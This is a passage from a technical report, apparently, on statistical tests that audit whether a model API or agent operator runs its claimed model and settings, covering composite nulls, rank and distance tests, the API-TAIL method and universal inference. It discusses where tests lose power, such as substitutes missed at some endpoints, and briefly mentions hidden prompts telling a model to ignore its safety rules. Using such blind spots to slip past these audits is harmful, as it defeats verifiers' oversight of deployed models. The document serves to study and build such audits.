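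Now suppose the operator samples at T = 1.0, and two tokens are tied at 50% each. A shift of 0.063 nats makes the split 51.6% to 48.4%. Greedy decoding may switch to a completely different text, but a sampling agent chooses the favoured token only 1.6 percentage points more often. If the leading token is 4 nats ahead, the same shift changes its probability by about 0.1 points. In a real example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gives "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%. In another run, both are at 46.6%, with "have" very slightly ahead. The total variation distance between the two runs at that token is about 3 points.

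An exact-match check can therefore flag nearly every honest operator whose hardware differs from the verifier's, while a test on the distribution of outcomes may pass them all. Du and colleagues found that a Qwen model with three billion parameters wrote the same code in both 16-bit formats for only 26.2% of programming problems, but for 97.6% of problems the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed. On 100 maths problems, 19 of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong, but it got 27 right in one format and 28 in the other. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at T = 0.7 in BF16, average accuracy on the 500 maths problems had a standard deviation of 0.3–0.6 points across six combinations of GPU count and batch size. They took only four samples per problem, so chance alone could plausibly explain that spread.

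Accuracy is a coarse measure, so a finer test could still detect the rounding. As a rough calculation, suppose every token in a 1,000-token reply is a choice between two options, where one leads by 4 nats and changing the GPU type shifts that lead by 0.063 nats. The KL divergence is then about 0.035 nats per reply, so a verifier who scored every token under both GPU types could reach a likelihood ratio of 20 after about 85 replies. Counting actions is less sensitive, but repeating one prompt can still bias the count. If the shift favours escalation in the shop's example, the escalation rate at T = 0.7 rises from 4.4% to about 4.8% and stays there however often the verifier repeats the prompt. Across many different prompts, such shifts should partly cancel.

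Some models are also much more sensitive than others to changes in numerical precision or inference engine. Du and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave a different first token in BF16 and FP16 on every prompt, and that the 1.5-billion-parameter version has similar problems with BF16. Masoudian and colleagues found that, under greedy decoding, the smaller version's scores differed by an average of 2.5 points between Hugging Face's library and vLLM, while the Llama and Gemma models' scores barely changed. Pape and colleagues found that engines still differed when sampling at T = 0.7, although the hidden defaults presumably still applied and could explain much of the difference.

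All of these experiments used single prompts, but small shifts can add up over an agent's many steps. A verifier who audits whole conversations should therefore measure the effects on whole conversations.

### Measuring the unknowns

With a copy of the claimed model, or access to a service it trusts, the verifier can work through its list before auditing anyone.

1. Write down the charge and the honest set, setting by setting, and ask the operator to agree to it. Date the document.
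2. Choose a baseline configuration and run the planned test on it against itself, with as many decisions as the real audit will use, to confirm the nominal error rate.
3. Change one setting at a time while keeping the model, and hold incidental inputs such as the date fixed. Record how far the action rates move and how often the test now flags the model.
4. Combine the settings that made a difference, because their effects may overlap, as Ollama's two defaults did.
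5. Sort the unknowns into those the verifier can list, as Mei and colleagues do with their pool of configurations, those it has to fit, and those that call for a tolerance or more disclosure. Deterministic software or shared random seeds can shrink the numerical part.

In the third step, the verifier needs roughly 7,000 independent runs in each configuration to measure a change in a 10% handover rate to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence. That is practical for single tool choices, but long conversations take a lot of compute, so the verifier may have to settle for a less precise estimate and a shorter audit. The exercise also covers only settings that someone thought to list, so the verifier should try a wide variety of plausible prompts rather than one or two.

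The sizes in the table are starting points for planning. Most come from benchmark scores, and a five-point change in maths accuracy doesn't correspond to any particular change in how often an agent escalates.

| Unknown | How to vary it | What to measure | Typical size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No prompt, the developer's default, and many plausible operator prompts | Action rates and share of audits flagged | From no visible effect to a flag in every audit (Miao and colleagues) |
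| Temperature and cutoffs | A grid over the permitted range | Action rates, especially of rare actions | Escalations rise from 4.4% to 9.0% between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0 in the shop's example |
| Repetition penalty | Off, and at each engine's default | Action rates in long conversations | 0–12 points of maths accuracy for a penalty of 1.1 (Pape and colleagues) |
| Start marker and prompt format | Compare the exact tokens that reach the model | Any mismatch, then action rates | 5–8 points of maths accuracy in affected models (Pape and colleagues) |
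| Serving engine, with defaults aligned | At least two engines | Action rates | 0–4 points on a small science test (Pape and colleagues) |
| Weight precision | Every build that the promise allows | Action rates and task success | 2–8 points of accuracy in work cited by Masoudian and colleagues |
| GPU type, with 16-bit arithmetic | Two or more GPU types | Sampled action rates; exact text only as a diagnostic | 31–100% of greedy texts change (Cooper and colleagues) |
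| GPU count and batch size, with 16-bit arithmetic | Several server loads and GPU counts | Sampled action rates | Sampled maths accuracy varies by 0.3–0.6 points (Yuan and colleagues) |

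## Testing against every listed configuration

The verifier can test the log against each honest configuration on the list and accuse the operator only if every test rejects. If any listed configuration could plausibly have produced the log, the operator may have followed its claimed policy. The p-value for the whole list is therefore the largest of the individual p-values.

Suppose the verifier whose copy of the model hands over 10% of cases has now tried five system prompts that the operator might use, and they give handover rates of 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. The table shows the p-value against each rate for two possible logs of 1,000 decisions. The test uses the same normal approximation as before and again checks only for too many handovers.

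| Honest handover rate | p-value for 135 handovers | p-value for 150 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| 9% | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| 10% | 0.0001 | below 0.000001 |
| 11% | 0.006 | 0.00003 |
| 12% | 0.07 | 0.002 |

With 150 handovers, the largest p-value is about 0.002, so the verifier flags the operator at the 5% level. With 135, a test against the 10% rate alone would reject strongly, but the count is still consistent with the 12% prompt, so the verifier does not flag the operator. The new rule requires at least 137 handovers for a flag. The honest operator whose extra sentence about upset customers produced the 12% rate now has a 5% chance of being falsely accused, down from 67% with the single reference.

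### Why the number of configurations doesn't matter

A verifier who tests an operator every month has to divide the 5% among its tests, but the largest-p-value rule needs no such correction. Let P₁, …, P_K be the distributions of the log under the K honest configurations, and let pⱼ be the p-value against Pⱼ. Each test is valid on its own, so Pⱼ(pⱼ ≤ α) ≤ α. Now suppose the operator runs configuration i. If the largest p-value is at or below α, then pᵢ must be too, which gives

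Pᵢ(max p ≤ α) ≤ Pᵢ(pᵢ ≤ α) ≤ α

This holds for every i and doesn't depend on K. The proof also doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because they all use the same log. A verifier would need a multiple-testing correction if it accused the operator whenever any single test rejected.

Berger proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a 1980 report that became a paper in *Technometrics* in 1982. His example was a buyer of upholstery fabric with nine standards to check, including strength, shrinkage and flammability. The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard. The buyer tests each standard separately at the full significance level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Accepting the fabric corresponds to accusing the operator, since both mean rejecting every part of the null. Berger thought the method too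 simple to be new, although he couldn't find it in the quality-control textbooks, and he credited a special case to a 1978 paper on comparing regression lines.

Statisticians now call this an intersection–union test. In the abstract of the lecture *Intersection-Union Tests*, Berger (2016) recommends it when the null is conveniently expressed as a union of sets, and a list of configurations is such a union.

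Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the error rate reaches the full 5% in the worst case. For the fabric, the worst case is narrowly failing one standard and easily meeting the rest. In the handover example, it is the operator at 12%. An honest operator at 10% would exceed the new limit in only about one log in 20,000.

A verifier who watches the log as it grows can use e-values in the same way, by computing one against each configuration and keeping the smallest. The smallest can't exceed the e-value against the configuration the operator really runs, so its expected value is also at most 1. Suppose the verifier fixed a rival rate of 15% in advance. With 135 handovers, the likelihood ratio is 200 against the 10% configuration but 1.1 against the 12% one. With 150 handovers, the smallest ratio is 54, which is above the threshold of 20.

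### What an added configuration costs

Each configuration added to the list can make real deviations harder to detect. Suppose a substitute model hands over 15% of cases. The table shows how the verifier's power, still with 1,000 decisions, changes as the verifier adds honest prompts with higher handover rates to the list.

| Highest honest rate on the list | Share of handovers above which the verifier flags | Power against the 15% substitute |
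|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 99.9% |
| 11% | 12.6% | 98% |
| 12% | 13.7% | 88% |
| 13% | 14.7% | 59% |
| 14% | 15.8% | 24% |

Adding a hundred more prompts with handover rates between 8% and 12% would not reduce the test's power, because the 12% prompt already sets the limit, but adding a single prompt at 14% would remove most of it. A verifier should therefore find out which configuration sets the limit and ask whether the operator could plausibly be running it. If 12% counts as honest, counting handovers cannot expose a substitute that hands over 11% of cases, however long the log is. The verifier would have to measure something else, such as how often the agent issues refunds.

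The table assumes that the verifier knows the honest rates exactly. If it estimates them from test runs, the number of configurations also matters. Acharyya and colleagues point out that, with a fixed number of runs per configuration, each extra configuration adds another chance that a noisy estimate will land near the tested rate by accident. The verifier would then clear an operator it should have flagged.

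The verifier can sometimes recover part of the lost power by testing each point at a higher level than the one it wants overall. *A novel finite-sample testing procedure for composite null hypotheses via pointwise rejection* (2026) takes this approach and gives formulas for how much higher the level can be. It also rejects a composite null only when it rejects every point. In the handover example, suppose the verifier tests each of the five rates for deviations in both directions, with 2.5% in each tail. If an operator at 12% has an unusually low count, the log still fits 10% or 11%, so only high counts can lead to a flag. The false accusation rate is then 2.5%, so the verifier could test each rate at the 10% level and stay within 5% overall. With very long logs, the rates are far enough apart for unlucky counts to fall between them, so the verifier can no longer use a higher level.

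### Model equality testing

In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the rule in the first large audit of this kind. Their null contained two configurations, Meta's Llama weights in FP32 and in FP16, and they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both.

To compare two sets of answers, they count the positions at which two strings have the same token or character. Let k(y, y′) be that count for two answers to the same prompt. If y and y′ come from the reference and z and z′ from the service, the distance between the two distributions is

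MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. For one-token answers, it reduces to the sum of the squared differences in probability, so the three-tool agent at T = 0.7 and the same agent at T = 1.0 are 0.017 apart. To get a p-value, the verifier repeatedly draws both samples from the reference and checks how often the distance between them is at least as large as the observed one.

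The distance is computed at each position separately, so it can be zero for two different distributions, but it worked better than stricter alternatives on small samples. In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. The test was much worse at distinguishing FP16 from FP32. The second member of the null is therefore close to the first and probably reduces power less than a more distant one would, although Gao and colleagues warn that the rule may reduce power.

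For the audit, they tested at the 1% level and repeated each test on ten samples. An endpoint failed if at least half the tests rejected. On the smaller models they used three sets of prompts (Wikipedia passages, programming problems and general instructions), and failing on any one set meant failing the audit. They did correct for using three sets, dividing the 1% by three.

Perplexity's endpoints for all four models were among the 11 that failed. In one example, three of Perplexity's continuations of a book listing gave the same publisher and year, while the reference's continuations varied more. Gao and colleagues had requested a temperature of 1, and they took this as a sign that Perplexity's answers were less random than the reference's. A different temperature or cutoff could produce that pattern without any change of model. For one Llama model, Perplexity's distance from the reference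 was 0.03, about the same as the distance between that model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of the distance whether an operator swapped the model or changed a setting.

At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed anything that would alter the answers. Fireworks AI reported that it cached answers to similar prompts, and one of its endpoints failed. Together.ai reported quantization, and all its endpoints passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together, but according to the paper, the company did not know about the research before its release. The results cover services from 2024 and two levels of precision. The null hypothesis did not allow for variation in system prompts, penalties or sampling software, so the 11 failures are weak evidence of substitution.

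### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Gao and colleagues' test needs several answers to the same prompt, and a dishonest operator could notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues' test, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (ICLR 2026), needs only one answer per prompt, and the prompts can come from ordinary user conversations. They expect this to make the audit harder to recognise, but they didn't test whether an operator could still spot it.

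The verifier sends each of 100 prompts to the service once and runs its own copy 100 times on each prompt. It then uses the copy to score all the answers. At each position in an answer, the copy ranks every token in the vocabulary by probability, with the most likely token at rank 1. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up entirely of the copy's top choices scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score.

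For each prompt, let r be the share of the copy's 100 answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the copy's, so r is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test sorts the n values of r and compares them with evenly spaced ones:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

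With four prompts, evenly spaced values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the minimum of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 would mean the service's answers are consistently odder than the copy's. They give 0.61, above the 5% limit.

Zhu and colleagues measured power by replacing a varying share of the answers, from none to all, and averaging the power over that range. When the replacement answers came from a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2, the rank test averaged 39% and the distance test 21%. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test did much better against hidden prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, averaging 86% or more.

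Their null contains a single configuration and assumes both sides use the same decoding settings, so it has the weakness of any single reference. When they ran the same Llama model on two types of GPU, the rank test flagged a difference in 9.4% of trials and the distance test in 14.2%, although both tests had a nominal false positive rate of 5%. They counted both results as passes because their threshold for a significant deviation was 50% of trials flagged.

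The distance test flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial, apparently because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the flag rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the endpoint in only 19% of trials even with the space missing. Few verifiers would think to list a missing space as a configuration, so the choice of test matters as well as the list.

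A verifier could run the rank test against each configuration on a list and take the largest p-value. With 16 configurations, 100 prompts and 100 local answers per prompt, it would have to generate 160,000 answers for a single audit.

### Fitting a temperature and counting odd replies

*API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that uses a much longer list of configurations and doesn't require generating new answers to the audit prompts locally. The test is designed to detect partial substitution, in which the operator sends perhaps one request in ten to a cheaper model. The idea is that honest settings such as temperature shift all the replies somewhat, while a substitute adds a few replies that are unusual at any temperature.

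First, the verifier runs each reply through its own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising every token is. A token's surprisal at temperature T is s = −log(probability). Before the model draws a token, its surprisal has an expected value H (the entropy) and a variance σ², both of which the verifier can compute from the probabilities of all possible tokens. The score for a reply is its total excess surprisal in standard deviations:

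z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

In the three-tool example at T = 1.0, "escalate" has a surprisal of 2.41, while the expected surprisal is 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.65. A one-token reply of "escalate" therefore has a score of 2.4, and "refund" has a score of −0.65. A reply of 30 such tokens needs about 10.7 nats of excess surprisal to reach a score of 3. One token with a probability just under one in 100,000 would be enough if the rest of the reply were typical.

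Next, the verifier fits one temperature to the whole batch. If the operator samples at a low temperature and the verifier scores at T = 1.0, nearly all the replies look too predictable and get negative scores. The verifier tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero.

The verifier then counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, an honest batch of 200 would contain about 0.3 such replies on average. Real scores don't follow the curve that closely, and penalties or a default system prompt leave traces that no choice of temperature can remove. The verifier therefore sets the threshold by simulation. For each listed configuration, it generates honest replies, simulates 2,000 audits, repeats the temperature fit in each audit, and finds the count that only 5% of the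 audits exceed. It uses the largest of these counts as the threshold.

This is equivalent to the largest-p-value rule, because a count above the largest threshold is above the threshold for every configuration. The same proof shows that the false accusation rate is at most 5% for each listed configuration, apart from simulation error. The simulated audits include the temperature fit, so the threshold already accounts for the verifier choosing the temperature after seeing the replies. However, the guarantee holds only for the temperatures and other settings in the simulations. A later section covers fitting with a guarantee for a whole range of settings.

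The lists had 16 to 19 configurations. They included several temperatures and cutoffs, a default system prompt, compressed weights, presence penalties of 1.5 and 2.0, and repetition penalties of 1.05 and 1.10.

### Results on real endpoints

Mei and colleagues tried this on two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, with short replies of up to 30 tokens and long ones of up to 400. They bought replies from 26 honest endpoints and from seven endpoints serving possible substitutes. To simulate a cheating operator, they mixed a substitute's replies with honest ones they generated themselves. The table gives the highest false accusation rate among the honest endpoints, with 200 replies per audit, and the power when 10% of replies come from the main substitute. The main substitute for Qwen is the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by a third-party provider, and the one for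 Gemma is a cheaper model from the same family.

| Claimed model and reply length | Highest false accusation rate | Power with 200 replies | Power with 400 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

The 6.9% is above the simulations' 5% target, which suggests that at least one honest endpoint behaves a little differently from everything on the list. It is still below the researchers' own limit of 10%. Mei and colleagues classed these endpoints as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short check that the service applied the temperature setting, but nobody inspected the weights. They analysed ten less regular endpoints separately.

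The experiments covered 16 combinations of claimed model, reply length and substitute endpoint. With 10% substitution and 200 replies, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of them. A DeepSeek model was the easiest substitute to detect, with power of 56–96% even when it supplied 5% of the replies. An audit costs less than 16 cents in charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU.

The previous release of Qwen is harder to catch because it writes more like the claimed model. For short Qwen replies, the threshold was 7, so at least eight of the 200 replies had to stand out. With 10% substitution, only about 20 replies come from the substitute, so roughly two in five of those must stand out, or fewer if some of the claimed model's own replies do too.

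The test almost always missed Qwen3.6-27B when the model came from its developer's own platform and wrote long replies. Power never exceeded 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 replies. When the third-party provider served the same model, power was 98% with 25% substitution and only 200 replies. Detection can therefore depend heavily on how the substitute is served, which a verifier can't know in advance. The experiments also didn't test substitution above 25%. If an operator replaces the model completely, every reply shifts, and the fitted temperature could absorb part of that shift.

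### What the fit and the long list contribute

Mei and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they fixed the temperature at 1 instead of fitting it, power fell to zero in three of the four rows of the table and barely changed for short Gemma replies. Without the fit, the threshold has to cover the most extreme temperature on the list, which makes it too high for a few odd replies to exceed.

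The way the verifier fits the temperature also affects the test's power. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives more weight to replies with a larger total variance, while *API-TAIL* weights all replies equally. The two methods produced nearly the same temperatures, but equal weights left fewer odd replies under the honest configurations that differ in more than temperature, so the verifier could use a lower threshold. For long Qwen replies, equal weights lowered the threshold from 10 to 5 and raised power by 63 percentage points.

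The false accusation rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint was 26.9% when the list left out the five penalty configurations and 3.5% when it included them. The researchers had included penalties because they already knew that this endpoint used one. An auditor without that knowledge could easily have left them out.

Access to all the token probabilities also helps. Many services report only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and when the researchers restricted the scoring to those, power on long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8%. The tokens that reveal a substitute are often very unlikely under the claimed model, so they fall outside the top 20.

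The two older tests had zero power against 10% substitution when Mei and colleagues calibrated them on the same list, using short replies and 200 requests. In a separate check closer to the original design of Gao and colleagues' test, with ten answers per prompt and 11 honest configurations, that test still had zero power against 25% substitution. Mei and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But the result fits the handover example, where a longer list means a higher threshold. A temperature change affects all the answers, so a test that reacts to any difference needs a high threshold to pass every honest temperature. Partial substitution can stay below that threshold because it affects only a few answers.

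A verifier can lose more power than necessary if it measures every log against a single reference and raises the threshold until all honest configurations pass. Suppose the three-tool agent may honestly run at T = 0.7 or T = 1.0, which are 10.6 percentage points apart in total variation distance. A substitute chooses "refund" 77.1% of the time, like the agent at T = 0.7, but looks up the order only 8.5% of the time and escalates 14.4%. It is 10 points from T = 0.7, so a test that allows distances of up to 10.6 points from T = 0.7 will pass it. It is also 16 points from T = 1.0, and with 1,000 decisions, separate tests against the two temperatures would both reject it. The verifier can therefore regain power by comparing the log with each configuration's own distribution, if it can simulate them all.

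### Honest operators outside the list

The proof protects only operators whose configuration is on the list. One Qwen endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, even though the list included a default system prompt. This seriously limits the test's use for auditing agents, because nearly every commercial agent has an operator-written system prompt. The shop with the disputed log couldn't use the test safely unless the operator disclosed its prompt.

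Several endpoints compress their weights to FP4, a 4-bit format, and all of them passed on short replies. On long replies, the three Qwen endpoints passed, but the test flagged the five Gemma endpoints in 2–53% of audits. Some of the Gemma endpoints also ignored the requested temperature, so compression may not be the only cause.

An operator can also fall outside the list by mixing configurations that are on it. Suppose the list contains two prompts, with handover rates of 8% and 12%, and the operator uses each for half of its customers. The overall rate is 10%. If the verifier tests for deviations in both directions using 10,000 decisions, it will almost certainly reject both prompts and flag the operator, even though the operator used only listed prompts. To avoid this, the verifier can accept any overall rate from 8% to 12%, or ask the operator which prompt was used for each conversation.

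To allow for differences in how a prompt is worded, Acharyya and colleagues use a composite null made up of all the irrelevant rewordings of a question. They apply it to their question about Ronald Fisher, varying his title, the form of his name and phrases such as "was a" and "worked as a". The test samples m of these wordings, asks the model each one r times, and asks the question under test r times as well. It rejects if the share of yes answers to that question differs by more than a margin ε from the share for every sampled wording:

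minⱼ |p̂ⱼ − p̂′| > ε

Their analysis gives a rough idea of how many wordings a verifier would need. Suppose the honest rates are spread evenly over a range of width w and the verifier can measure them exactly. The probability that all m sampled wordings miss an honest rate by more than ε is then at most (1 − ε/w)ᵐ. For a range of four percentage points and a margin of one point, 11 wordings bring this below 5%. However, their measurements for the Fisher question didn't show an even spread, and a sample of 11 could easily miss a rare wording with an unusual effect.

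Measuring the rates takes many more runs. The proof adds an error term of 2m/√r, so with 11 wordings it would take about 4.8 million runs of each to reduce that term to one percentage point. Acharyya and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose for small margins. They collected about 20 million yes-or-no answers from Llama-3-8B, which took 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU and cost about $200. The test then largely stopped rejecting the version with full stops in Fisher's initials. It still detected the change when the question called Fisher a eugenicist instead of a statistician, and with enough answers it also detected "geneticist".

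One-word answers from a small model take very little compute to collect. A support conversation can run to thousands of tokens and several tool calls, so on the same compute budget a verifier could run each prompt far fewer times and would have to accept a wider margin.

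## Universal inference when a setting must be fitted from the data

A list of configurations can include several temperatures, but an operator may choose any value between them. *API-TAIL* fits the temperature to the replies, but its guarantee covers only the temperatures it simulates. The split likelihood ratio test of Wasserman and colleagues also fits the unknown setting, but it keeps the false accusation rate at or below the chosen level for every value in the honest range.

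### Why the usual threshold fails

The textbook test fits the data twice, once using only honest configurations and once without that restriction, and divides the second likelihood by the first. The freer fit always does at least as well, so even an honest operator gets a ratio of 1 or more, and the verifier has to know how far above 1 it tends to go. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that, in large samples, twice the logarithm of the ratio follows a chi-squared distribution if the null is true. If the honest set fixes one quantity that the freer fit can vary, the 5% threshold is 3.84, which corresponds to a ratio of 6.8.

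Wilks's result needs a regular model, in which the likelihood changes smoothly with the setting, the true value lies inside the setting's range rather than at its edge, and different values give different distributions. An audit can easily break all three conditions. As a top-p cutoff changes, tokens switch abruptly between possible and impossible. A substitution share of zero is at the edge of its range. And if the operator sends no requests to a substitute, the outputs don't depend on which substitute it would have used.

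Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, recount how the last two problems misled statisticians for years. Statisticians wanted to test whether data come from one bell curve or a mixture of two. In 1971 one researcher conjectured that the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and in 1977 another guessed something between one and two. For a version in which the second curve can lie anywhere, theorists later proved that the statistic grows without limit as the sample size n increases, roughly like log log n. This growth is so slow that simulations barely show it (log log n rises from 1.9 to 2.6 between a thousand and a million observations), but it means that no fixed threshold is right for every sample size.

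A verifier could instead simulate the threshold from the best-fitting honest configuration. Wasserman and colleagues tried this on a mixture of two bell curves with 200 observations. The test with the simulated threshold kept to its intended error rate and had more power than their own test, but they point out that this error rate isn't guaranteed in this problem, even for large samples.

### Fit on one half, test on the other

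Their test avoids the problem by never using the same data to choose the rival hypothesis and to test it.

1. Split the log into two halves without regard to the outcomes.
2. Use the first half to choose a rival, r, which can be any distribution over the agent's actions.
3. Compute the likelihood of the second half under r, and divide it by the highest likelihood that any honest configuration gives the second half.
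4. Accuse the operator if the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

With L₀ for the likelihood of the second half and H for the honest set, the ratio is

E = L₀(r) / max over θ in H of L₀(θ)

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the operator runs some honest configuration θ*. The maximum in the denominator is at least L₀(θ*), so E is at most L₀(r)/L₀(θ*). Once the first half has fixed r, the expected value of that last ratio under θ* is

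Σ L₀(θ*) × L₀(r)/L₀(θ*) = Σ L₀(r) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over every second half that θ* could produce. E is therefore an e-value, and by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. The proof doesn't use smoothness, a large sample or a sensible choice of r, so a poor rival costs only power.

Take the operator whose honest handover rate may be anything from 8% to 12%. Suppose its log has 1,000 decisions, with 75 handovers in each half of 500. The first half suggests a rival rate of 15%, and the best honest rate for the second half is 12%, so

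E = (0.15/0.12)⁷⁵ × (0.85/0.88)⁴²⁵ ≈ 7.3

This is below 20, although the largest-p-value rule gave a p-value of about 0.002 for the same 150 handovers. At the same rate, the verifier would need about 1,500 decisions to reach 20.

### An unknown temperature

With a copy of the weights, a verifier can apply the test to individual tokens. It feeds the logged text through its copy once and stores the logits at every position. It can then compute the log-likelihood at any temperature without running the model again:

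log L(T) = Σₜ [ℓₜ(chosen token)/T − log Σⱼ exp(ℓₜ(j)/T)]

This curve is concave in 1/T, so it has a single peak and a simple search finds the true maximum. Finding the true maximum matters because the proof requires the denominator to be at least as large as the likelihood under the operator's own setting.

Suppose the three-tool agent's log has 200 decisions, and each half contains 77 refunds, 9 order lookups and 14 escalations. The temperature that best fits the second half is about 0.88, which predicts 70% refunds, 23% lookups and 7% escalations. Using the first half's frequencies as the rival gives a likelihood ratio of about 3,200 on the second half. The ratio is this large because no temperature produces both so many escalations and so few lookups. If the verifier counted only escalations, a temperature of 1.4 would fit them exactly.

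Cutoffs make the search harder. For a top-k cutoff, the verifier can repeat the fit for each permitted k. With top-p, changing the temperature can change which tokens survive, so the likelihood can jump. If the verifier cannot find the exact maximum, the test remains valid with any larger number in the denominator. For models from genetics, Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad (2025), in *Universal inference for variance components*, ignore a constraint when they maximise the null likelihood, which simplifies the search and cannot lower the maximum.

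A loose bound can make the test much less able to detect a deviation, though. The tokens that survive a top-p cutoff have total probability at least p, so dividing a token's original probability by p gives an upper bound on its probability after the cutoff. For p = 0.95 and a reply of 300 tokens, using this bound can multiply the denominator by nearly five million.

### Following an agent's log as it grows

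An agent's actions depend on what came before, so the verifier can't split the steps of a conversation at random. If conversations don't influence each other, the verifier can assign each whole conversation to one half of the data or the other. If the agent keeps a memory between conversations, the verifier can instead work through the log in order.

Before each action, the verifier predicts it with a rival based only on the past. It multiplies these predictions together and divides by the best honest likelihood of the whole record so far. With aᵢ for the action, hᵢ for the history and rᵢ₋₁ for the rival chosen before step i, the ratio after t actions is

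Mₜ = Πᵢ rᵢ₋₁(aᵢ | hᵢ) / max over θ in H of Πᵢ π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The verifier may check the ratio after every action and accuse the operator as soon as it reaches 20. The proof again replaces the best honest configuration with the operator's real one, which can only raise the ratio. The new ratio starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for a whole sequence, then implies that the new ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Wasserman and colleagues prove this for independent observations and extend it to dependent ones with conditional likelihoods.

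The verifier doesn't need a model of the customers or the tools. Given the history and the agent's action, a customer's next message has the same probability under every configuration, so it cancels from the ratio. This holds only if the log contains everything the agent saw.

The formula also assumes that an honest operator keeps one configuration throughout. An operator that rewrites its prompt every month may fit no single configuration, so the verifier should maximise the likelihood separately for each month, which raises the denominator. For handover counts, if the rival always predicts a rate above 12%, the verifier can more easily divide by the likelihood at a 12% rate throughout. Each factor then has an expected value of at most 1 for any honest rate up to 12%, even if the rate changes daily.

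Sometimes a verifier can score parts of a conversation but not the whole. *Universal Inference with Composite Likelihoods* (Nguyen, 2020) proves that the guarantee still holds if the verifier combines the partial likelihoods as a weighted geometric mean. For example, if a score for tool choices gives a ratio of 40 and a score for reply lengths in the same conversations gives 90, the combined ratio with equal weights is 60. Multiplying them to get 3,600 would count any shared evidence twice. Nguyen assumes independent repetitions, here whole conversations, but allows any dependence within each one.

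Repeating an ordinary test as the log grows does not give this protection. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often such a test raises false alarms in a system where one AI model grades another's answers. The grader regraded a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals so that changes in its grading could be detected. A z-test at the 5% level was repeated on a moving window after every regrading. When the grader had not changed, the test still raised an alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. In streams where the grader did change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second came before the change.

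An e-value method with an error limit of 10% raised false alarms in 2 of 60 unchanged streams on each dataset. On the first dataset it detected 97% of changes, compared with 73% for the z-test, though it took a median of 498 items to detect the subtlest one. The streams were simulated, with about 240 regradings each, and the unchanged grader's baseline was known exactly. Auditing an agent against an uncertain reference would be harder.

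### What the guarantee costs

The choice of rival greatly affects how much evidence a verifier gets from a log. The table compares four choices in the handover example, where honest rates run from 8% to 12% and the log has 150 handovers in 1,000 decisions. The last column shows the chance of detecting a substitute whose true rate is 15%, if the verifier checks once after 1,000 decisions.

| Rival | Ratio for this log | Decisions needed to reach 20 at a 15% rate | Power with 1,000 decisions |
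|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, fixed in advance | 54 | 750 | 62% |
| Every rate from 12% to 25% equally likely at first, updated after each decision | 12 | 1,150 | 45% |
| Fitted on one half and tested on the other | 7.3 | 1,500 | 23% |
| Past frequency, starting with half a handover in one decision | 1.4 | 1,740 | 20% |

The largest-p-value rule has 88% power in the same situation, so a verifier that can use it should. Among the alternatives in the table, a correct guess made in advance performs best, but a verifier rarely has one. Spreading the initial weight over plausible rates recovers much of the lost power, because every decision counts towards the test. The last method wastes its early predictions on implausible rates.

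The split test is weak partly because it makes far fewer false accusations than it is allowed to. With 1,000 decisions, it would flag an honest operator at 12% in fewer than one in a thousand logs, while the limit is 5%. Takatsu (2025), in *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference*, shows that the error rate can even fall to zero as the sample grows. The paper's correction replaces Markov's inequality with a normal approximation and adjusts for bias in the fitted rival. Under further conditions, this brings the error rate up to the allowed level in large samples, but it loses the guarantee for short logs.

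Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, derive a formula that helps with planning. In regular models, for small deviations and long logs, the average of twice the log ratio is approximately

p − d − d × m/(1 − m) + m × δ

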